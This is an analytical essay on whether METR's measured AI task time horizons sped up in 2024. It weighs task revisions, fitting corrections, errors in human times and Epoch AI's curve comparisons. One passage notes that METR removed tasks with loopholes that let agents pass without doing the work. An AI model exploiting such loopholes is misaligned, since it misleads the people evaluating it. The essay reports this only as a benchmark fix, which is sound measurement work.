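METR found the fast trend before the slow one. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024. It used only that year's models and showed horizons doubling every four months. The team then added older models to see whether the trend extended further back.

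According to an appendix to the paper, the doubling time in this early work, using HCAST and RE-Bench tasks alone, was about six months for models released since 2023 but about three months for models from 2024 alone. Only two of the models came from 2023, and Kwa and colleagues judged that the data could not support a robust extrapolation. They wrote the SWAA tasks to measure older models and fit a longer trend. So 2024 entered the analysis as the year of the first graph, and nobody had searched the series for the date when growth changed.

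Kwa and colleagues were cautious about the faster trend, which rested on only six models in the March 2025 version of their paper, published before o3 came out. They wrote that the difference might be noise and that future work should formally test for a change in slope. But they found that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), which they said might mean that growth was faster in 2024 and early 2025. A one-off jump would also have put o3 above the line, so this result is consistent with either explanation. The paper kept seven months as its headline figure when they presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

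In its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR went slightly further, saying there were reasons to think recent trends would predict future performance better than those from before 2024. But it was only "fairly confident" that horizons doubled between one and four times a year. That range includes both the seven-month doubling time and one as short as three months.

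By September 2025, Rein leaned towards the four-month trend, with very low confidence. He called fitting bent lines to 10 or 15 data points "pretty sketchy".

### Forecasting a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested how much their forecast date for a one-month horizon (167 working hours) depended on their data and methods. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes and recalculated the date each time. They resampled the tasks, the runs or the models, multiplied the human times by random errors, and varied the settings of the logistic fit. The 80% interval around their mid-2029 estimate was about two years wide.

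These variations all fit a single straight line to the whole period, so they measure how precisely the data determine its slope, assuming the slope stayed the same. The analysis also leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the main sources of uncertainty.

Using only models from 2024 and 2025 had a much larger effect. According to METR's announcement, it brought the date forward by about 2.5 years. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would move the date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and each takes seven months. A change in the growth rate affects every doubling still to come. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings:

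| Doubling time | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| 207 days | December 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2027 |
| 3 months | late 2026 |

The first date is about half a year earlier than the paper's central estimate because o3 was above the long-run trend. Extending the trend line back from mid-2029 puts it at only about one hour when o3 came out. A fit to recent models therefore gives an earlier date partly because it starts from a higher level, but mostly because it assumes faster growth.

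### Only record-setting models count

The trend uses only the best model at each point in time, as Rein explained on the podcast. Claude 3 Opus, for example, is excluded because its horizon in March 2024 was 6.4 minutes, below the 8.6 minutes that GPT-4 had reached four months earlier. This rule favours lucky measurements. If two models are equally capable, the one that happens to score higher is more likely to set a record. Lucky records become more likely as developers release more models, and the series has five models from 2019 to 2023 but seven from 2024 and early 2025. This could have made recent growth look somewhat faster, but it is unlikely to explain much of the twelvefold rise between GPT-4o and o3.

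The records also depend on which models METR tests and how well it sets them up. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. For the original paper, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes to the setup for the other models. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both came out in 2024, so METR's extra work could explain part of that year's rise.

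### The earliest points rest on very short tasks

GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of the SWAA tasks and GPT-3 on 65%. GPT-3 failed every longer task. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on the longer tasks. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. From GPT-4 onwards, models got almost all the SWAA tasks right, and their horizons depended mainly on the longer tasks.

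GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds is especially uncertain. Most SWAA tasks take people 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5 went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing somewhere between those lengths, but METR had too few tasks in that range to show exactly where.

METR also timed people differently on the two sets. For SWAA tasks, its own staff used a web app that counted only the time to read a question and answer it. For HCAST, the time included reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. In a sample of recordings, those two steps took up 25 to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

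A mismatch between the sets would change the long-run trend but not the trend since 2024. If the first three horizons in the table of nine models were too low by a factor of four compared with the rest, correcting them would lengthen the overall doubling time from 207 to 272 days and make the recent speed-up look larger. If they were too high by the same factor, correcting them would shorten the doubling time to 168 days and make the speed-up look smaller.

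Kwa and colleagues checked their full trend by fitting another to models from 2023 to 2025, without any SWAA tasks, and extending it back to 2019. The second trend had a doubling time of 172 days, which agreed with the full trend within the margin of error. That margin was wide, however, because there were so few models from 2023.

The early points have another weakness because the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available. METR instead tested substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it didn't measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again.

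Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise in 2024, from about 9 to 39 minutes, fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

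### Choosing where the trend starts

The growth rate depends heavily on the first model in the series. Each row below shows a line fitted to the nine models listed earlier, starting from a different model and ending with o3.

| First model | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 9 | 207 days |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8 | 194 days |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 7 | 160 days |
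| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6 | 140 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 104 days |

Each later start date gives a shorter doubling time. A break at the beginning of 2024 could produce this pattern, but so could an earlier break or a smooth acceleration.

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 came out eight weeks before 2024 began. Including it in the trend lengthens the doubling time from 104 to 140 days, because GPT-4o, released six months later, barely improved on its horizon. A trend that begins in 2024 therefore starts at the end of a flat stretch, which makes the growth that followed look steeper.

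A line that starts in 2024 measures recent growth, but testing whether growth changed requires fitting the earlier years too. Epoch AI later estimated a break date of October 2024 for METR's series. By then, three of the five models in the table's last row were already out.

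## Testing the 2024 speed-up against different tasks and statistics

A change in how METR measures time horizons affects the claim of a 2024 speed-up only if it multiplies recent models' horizons by a very different factor than older models'.

On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That 64-fold rise is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. If METR had overstated Opus 4.5's horizon twofold relative to GPT-4o's, there would be only five doublings, or one every 112 days. The overstatement would have to be about ninefold for the doubling time to match the long-run figure of 196 days.

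### The January 2026 task revision

METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1 in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR also switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

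| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision cut the doubling time by about a fifth, both for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The long-run figure stayed the same, but the three oldest points in that trend still come from TH1, so it mixes the two suites. The long-run points also fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

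The next table shows which models moved (horizons in minutes).

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, updated version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
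| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On average, the horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 models fell by 47%, or 0.9 doublings, while those for the five later models rose by 23%, or 0.3 doublings. So about three-quarters of the extra growth between the two groups comes from lower estimates for the 2023 models, and the rest comes from higher estimates for the 2025 models.

That matters because the trend supposedly changes speed at GPT-4. The table below splits the series at the updated GPT-4 and gives the average doubling time on each side.

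| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 (November 2023) | 157 days | 233 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 147 days | 116 days |

After November 2023, growth hardly changed on TH1 but became twice as fast on TH1.1. These are crude comparisons between single models, and the 233-day figure compares GPT-3.5's horizon on TH1 with GPT-4's on TH1.1. If GPT-3.5's horizon had also fallen by 57% on the new tasks, the earlier doubling time would be 157 days again, and growth would have sped up by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. Nobody knows what GPT-3.5 would have scored, because METR would have needed to change its agent software significantly to run it.

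METR considers TH1.1 an improvement overall, though it thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval. That is only mildly reassuring, because the interval describes the variation to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, and these sets overlap heavily, with 155 tasks in both (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Because of this overlap, the faster trend on TH1.1 also isn't independent confirmation of the faster trend on TH1. GPT-4's new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

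According to METR, the switch to Inspect had a small effect on most horizons. The effect on GPT-4o is harder to judge. Switching software alone lowered its horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, switching tasks alone lowered it to about 6, and making both changes lowered it to about 5. The trend since 2024 starts at about GPT-4o, so a lower horizon there makes the trend steeper.

The best models' time horizons have a different weakness, because they depend on long tasks whose lengths are mostly estimated. Adding more of these tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR has measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and uses estimates for the other 26.

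### The March 2026 correction and other ways to fit the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a research note for METR (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The old procedure's penalty for steep curves made all the curves slightly too shallow. A strong model's 50% point lies near the long end of the task suite, where a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's horizon came out too high. Weak models' horizons came out too low.

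The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' horizons by less, which changes the slope slightly. A 20% cut at the recent end is about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the 93-day doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 by about five days.

Barry then tried eleven alternative fits, including curves with different shapes, a ceiling on reliability just below 100%, and a rolling average. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, because its horizon of about 12 hours was near the upper end of the suite's task lengths, so the choice of curve mattered most for it. The reasonable fits still differed by only about 1.5x for its 50% horizon, and by less for most other models.

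With the standard curve, occasional failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon. In one test, Barry took the tasks that people finish in less than 15 minutes and changed all of Opus 4.6's occasional failures on them to successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths.

The fit that best predicted held-out tasks gave every model the same steepness. Estimating a separate steepness for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

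Barry also removed the publicly available tasks, which a developer could have trained on. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at machine learning research in general. Barry took the result as a sign that a handful of tasks can matter a lot.

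Most of these changes lower the newest models' horizons, so they flatten the recent trend somewhat. Barry's lowest combined estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 9 minutes, using only private tasks, a reliability ceiling and an allowance for errors in human times. Measured from GPT-4o's 5 minutes, that gives a doubling time of 106 days instead of 88, which is noticeably slower but still much faster than the long-run trend.

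The 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, but this is a weaker check than it looks because both come from the same two-parameter curve and so aren't fully independent estimates. For example, another METR (2026) note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, shows that a model that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The level of the 80% horizon is also very uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that it changes by about a factor of ten when tasks of the same length are allowed to differ in difficulty. If that factor is roughly the same for all models, the growth rate doesn't change.

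### Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their simpler version changes one term in the formula:

- straight line: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t
- flexible curve: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

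As before, p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The model's ability is α, and β is how strongly difficulty lowers the odds of success. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be nonlinear, but it never decreases, and it is the same for all models.

A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and allows a model's repeated runs of the same task to have similar results. These results are much more alike than the standard method assumes. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

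In both versions, f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a little extra ability raises the horizon a lot, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on held-out task families with 12 measures of prediction error. Both had lower error than the straight line on all 12, even when the straight line used the shared steepness that Barry had found best. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian place in the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the three fits were nearly the same.

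Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they didn't test for a break in 2024. But given their result, horizons could have risen sharply that year because models were passing through the easy range, while ability kept growing at its usual pace.

The timing fits reasonably well. On TH1, every record from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 was between 5 and 29 minutes. o1 passed 30 minutes that December, reaching 39. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings. At the end of 2023, 1.8 of those doublings remained on TH1, where the best horizon was 8.5 minutes, and 3.1 remained on TH1.1, where it was 3.6 minutes. The revision therefore moved more of the easy gains into 2024 and after, which may explain some of the faster growth on TH1.1.

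The flat range may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon was so unstable. When 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, a model succeeds on both about equally often, and a small change in the tasks can move the 50% point a long way.

Growth stayed much faster than the old rate after models passed 30 minutes, which suggests that easy gains were not the whole explanation. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days (115 days on TH1). The period is short and its endpoint is uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 is consistent with doubling times from 76 to 182 days, though even 182 days is a little faster than the long-run trend.

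Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results weakens the objection. They plotted each model's estimated ability, α, without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale, with R² of 0.996. The two agree because METR fits its straight line to results on tasks of all lengths, so the flat range has limited influence on any one estimate. METR's horizons for GPT-4-era models are therefore doubtful as literal task lengths but track ability well, so a bend in METR's series would mostly be a bend in measured ability too.

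So the easy range probably exaggerates the 2024 speed-up if horizons are read literally as the length of task a model can handle. It explains much less of the speed-up if that is read only as a rise in scores on METR's tasks.

### Uncertain human times

The standard method treats each task's human completion time as exact. Barry measured the error in these times using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. With errors that large, many of the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than recorded, because overestimated tasks are more likely to appear among the longest. That would make the horizon estimates for the best models too long.

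Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, SIMEX, adds extra random errors to the human times, measures how far the horizons rise, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. Using it, he estimated a reduction of about 30% for the best models, though he couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The errors made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, so correcting them would barely change most of the 2024 and 2025 series.

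SIMEX may also correct too much. Zhao, working on a different statistic from the same data, showed that adding errors produces the same rising pattern whether the recorded times scatter around the true times or the true times scatter around the recorded ones. In the second case, the backward extrapolation overshoots. A researcher's estimate could plausibly have either kind of error.

The most direct test of the growth rate came in late November 2026. A LessWrong author writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and then to the doubling times. The results separate level from slope quite cleanly:

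- Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking people's failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

The last result would hardly affect the growth rate even if the 28% applied to the oldest models and the 47% to the newest, since the two differ by only a fifth of a doubling. But the analysis used METR's own runs, so it doesn't show how a different set of tasks would affect the growth rate.

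Korenblit also refitted the trend, allowing for errors in human completion times and for a break. The best date for the break was early 2024, but a trend with that break fit only slightly better than a single line. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win". Assuming larger errors in the researchers' estimates changed the result little.

ErnestScribbler noted that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time and that the available data can't test. They would have finished faster, so METR would have recorded those tasks as too short and underestimated recent horizons. If the people timed on five-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on five-minute ones, the six doublings from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 would be seven, and the doubling time would be 80 days instead of 93.

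The bias could also be in the opposite direction. METR says the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, and its machine learning research tasks are among the longest in the suite. If less experienced people took longer on those research tasks, recent horizons would be too high. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

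### Which changes alter the slope

Redefining the horizon can change its growth rate far more than any of these corrections. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed, instead of the length at which the AI succeeds 50% of the time. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

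Much of the difference could come from how the new horizon is defined. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is where two falling success curves cross, the AI's and the human's. If the AI's curve has steepness a, the human curve has a lower steepness b, and neither steepness changes, the crossing point grows a / (a − b) times as fast as the 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale. A human curve 72% as steep as the AI's would be enough to shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. The same multiplier would apply before and after 2024, so the shorter doubling time measures how quickly AI is approaching human reliability and isn't evidence of a speed-up.

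Among the changes that keep METR's definition, the choice of tasks affects the slope most. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, and Kinniment and colleagues' newer suite, TH2, could change it again. The March 2026 correction and Barry's other adjustments lower the newest models' time horizons most, so they slow the recent trend, though only moderately. Uncertain human times and failed human attempts mostly affect the level of the time horizons.

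The estimated pace since 2024 changes little across these tests, staying at roughly 90 to 110 days per doubling. The estimate for the years before 2024 is much less certain because it depends on a few old models, and especially on whether GPT-4's horizon was closer to 4 minutes or 9. The size of the speed-up is therefore less certain than the pace since 2024.

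## Comparing one line, two lines and smooth curves

An analyst who claims that a trend broke should show that a line with a break fits the data better than both a single straight line and a curve that speeds up gradually. Epoch AI published the fullest comparison of this kind in April 2026.

### Eight curves and four measures

The study used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the series starts in March 2022
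- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index, built from question-by-question results on several sets of hard problems
- an index of scores on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for the time horizon |
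|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | steady doubling time |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for reasoning models | possible jump and a new doubling time |
| Line with an optional break | one line, or two if BIC favours a break | doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | doubling time shortens slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
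| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Because the time horizon is measured on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. None of the smooth curves slows down over time, so the study could find a gradual speed-up but not a gradual slowdown.

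Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways. One version keeps only models that set a record on release, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into a score for every day, either by holding the score constant until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight line guards against progress looking faster just because one advance was split into several releases.

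Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured the curve's error on the following six months of results, then added one more data point and repeated these steps until the data ran out. The first fit used models up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

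Epoch AI picked the curve with the lowest root mean square error, a measure of average error that penalizes large misses most. The main test was predicting six months ahead. Epoch AI chose that period in advance, which kept it from choosing whichever period gave the most striking result. It also scored predictions for the next model alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months ahead.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

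Other trend models outperformed a single line on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, the best was the reasoning split, which includes a jump and a line two to three times steeper for reasoning models. The broad result was the same in all four versions of the data.

That is good evidence that growth since 2023 hasn't been steady, but much weaker evidence of a sudden break. On each of the three measures, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

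The reasoning split also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 which models belonged on which line. A forecaster in mid-2024 could have drawn a quadratic, but wouldn't have known that a new group of models would soon need a separate line.

A small lead in prediction error can depend on a single model. To see how easily the ranking could change, Epoch AI dropped one model at a time, or a continuous tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. It also counted a curve among the best-performing if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. With 20 models or fewer, one rerun is enough to reach 5%, so the rule easily admits runners-up.

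Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. A formal test has a known rate of false alarms, and nobody knows that rate for the 5% rule. The six-month windows also overlap, so one unusual model affects the prediction error in every window that contains it. The check shows which curves predict nearly as well as the best one, but it doesn't give the probability that any of them is right.

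On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on that setting. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so even a real speed-up would be hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them easy to train for with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

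### The ECI break of April 2024

Epoch AI had earlier used a simpler method to report an ECI break, dated to 8 April 2024. It fitted two connected lines to the 17 record-setting models among 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. The fitted slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up of 1.85x with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x.

This analysis compared the two lines only with a single line and left smooth growth for later work. The 17 published scores are enough to try other curves. The table below adds a quadratic and two separate lines split at the first reasoning models, in September 2024. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works like BIC but penalizes extra parameters less at this sample size. Lower values are better for both.

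| Curve | AIC | BIC | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 10.9 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | rising from 6 to 16 |
| Two lines meeting in April 2024 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Two separate lines, divided in September 2024 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 8.3, then 13.5, after a jump of 4.7 points |

All three alternatives score better than the single line, but they are hard to tell apart. The two lines that meet in April 2024 lead the quadratic by only 1.6 on BIC, far too little to choose between them. The last row has a slight advantage because its score includes no penalty for choosing the date. Allowing a jump lowers the later slope from 15.5 to 13.5 points a year, so some of the faster growth in Epoch AI's fit may be a one-off rise.

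Even the evidence against a single line is moderate. Epoch AI calculated from the AIC scores that the data support two lines 13.5 times as strongly as one. The standard correction for small samples reduces that to about 4, and neither figure fully accounts for the search through 5,000 dates. When Epoch AI resampled the records, two lines scored better on BIC about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, acknowledges that a single break is a simple scenario and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

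The slope before the break is especially uncertain. The first four records came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, and rose from 104 to 119 points. From the last of them, GPT-3.5, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the index rose only about 4 points a year. Starting the series at GPT-3.5 would therefore make the speed-up look much larger.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI started at GPT-4 instead and found that the ECI rose 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The 6-point figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. A line through the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises about 11 points a year.

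Leaving out GPT-4 would shrink the speed-up from more than 2x to about 1.3x. The reasoning line would still start about five points above the non-reasoning line, so the jump is better supported than the change in slope. GPT-4 belongs in the series, because the frontier barely moved for a year after it. But with GPT-4 included, a single line for all non-reasoning models averages a nearly flat year with a fast one. Progress among non-reasoning models had already picked up by spring 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out.

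Epoch AI's earlier method found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, which is also far smaller than the two- to threefold difference in slope in the April 2026 study. The estimated speed-up evidently depends on the type of curve and the period it covers, as well as on the measure.

### Curves that agree about the past

METR had compared curves for the time horizon in its original paper, but with different rivals. It fitted three to models released between 2019 and March 2025:

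- a linear curve, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year
- an exponential curve, in which it doubles at regular intervals
- a hyperbolic curve, in which it becomes infinite at a fixed date

The exponential curve fit much better than the other two. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because it found no sign of a slowdown in the data. Since the data cover only the rising part of the curve, small changes in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

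None of these curves contains a break. The comparison rules out growth much slower or much faster than exponential, but growth whose doubling time shortened from seven months to four would fall between the exponential and hyperbolic curves. The exponential curve's better fit therefore doesn't show that the doubling time stayed the same.

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used individual task results from TH1.1 to test a different set of shapes for the rise in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off towards a ceiling. All four predicted the task results about equally well, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.067. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differed greatly (95% intervals in brackets).

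| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Rise towards a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

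The three rising curves reach a one-month horizon less than a year apart, and their intervals overlap. Their central dates for a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, are two and a half years apart. Moss concluded that the choice between the curves depends mostly on what a forecaster already believed.

METR puts the typical error in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. This noise makes it hard to distinguish two curves that stay within a factor of two of each other over the measured period, even if they diverge later.

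Moss's result has less bearing on whether growth changed in 2024, because the TH1.1 data start in 2023 and leave out most of the slow years. A straight line through those data gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. When Moss added the older models, the data showed a visible kink that a single smooth trend did not follow well, though the four shapes still scored almost the same. Moss thought a break around the release of o1 looked better by eye than one line on METR's original chart, but didn't fit a model with that break, partly because each fit took a long time to run.

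### Nine other benchmarks

If the fast pace came from something specific to METR's tasks, it shouldn't appear on other benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) checked nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, programming problems and tasks that use websites and desktop software.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, so METR calculated the horizon that would produce that score. To do this, it estimated how long people would take on the tasks and assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite. Where results were available separately for easier and harder tasks, METR could estimate the steepness instead of assuming it.

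In mathematics, science and programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months, according to reports of how far cars travelled before the driver had to take over. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

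These results support a fast recent pace more than they support a break in 2024, since some of the benchmarks have little data from before that year. The earliest model in the data for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. The human times are also rough. For one mathematics benchmark, Kwa timed a personal attempt at a sample of the questions.

The method doesn't work on video benchmarks, because a video's length hardly affected whether a model could answer questions about it. METR left these benchmarks out of the main analysis. METR also thinks researchers may tend to create benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make fast growth look more common than it is.

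### Whether the scale could create the bend

All these comparisons treat equal steps on a chart as equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that represents a fixed amount of progress. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If the true size of a step is unknown, stretching part of the scale can create or remove a bend in the trend.

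For example, Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, which is large but much less extraordinary. The data can't show which scale measures capability itself.

The ECI gets its scale from a formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

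Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function METR uses. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it. These distances depend on the shape of σ, which analysts chose by convention.

Lewis also suggests how the scale could have produced the 2024 bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The index may so have tilted towards the skills in which new models were improving fastest. METR's suite also joins two different sets of tasks, the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. If HCAST separates models more sharply than SWAA, steady progress would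 appear to speed up when models reached the HCAST tasks.

In that case, the same distortion would affect both the ECI and the time horizon, so their agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change in its tasks, shows no speed-up, which is consistent with this explanation.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and there are reasons to doubt that the scale explains everything. The ECI formula already estimates a separate α for each benchmark, so sharper benchmarks don't automatically produce faster measured progress. The shape of σ also seems to matter little for the broad trend. Lewis notes that a version of σ with straight sides fits the benchmark scores about as well, and that replacing ECI scores with ranks gives a similar picture. None of this rules out a tilt towards coding and mathematics, which is the stronger part of the objection.

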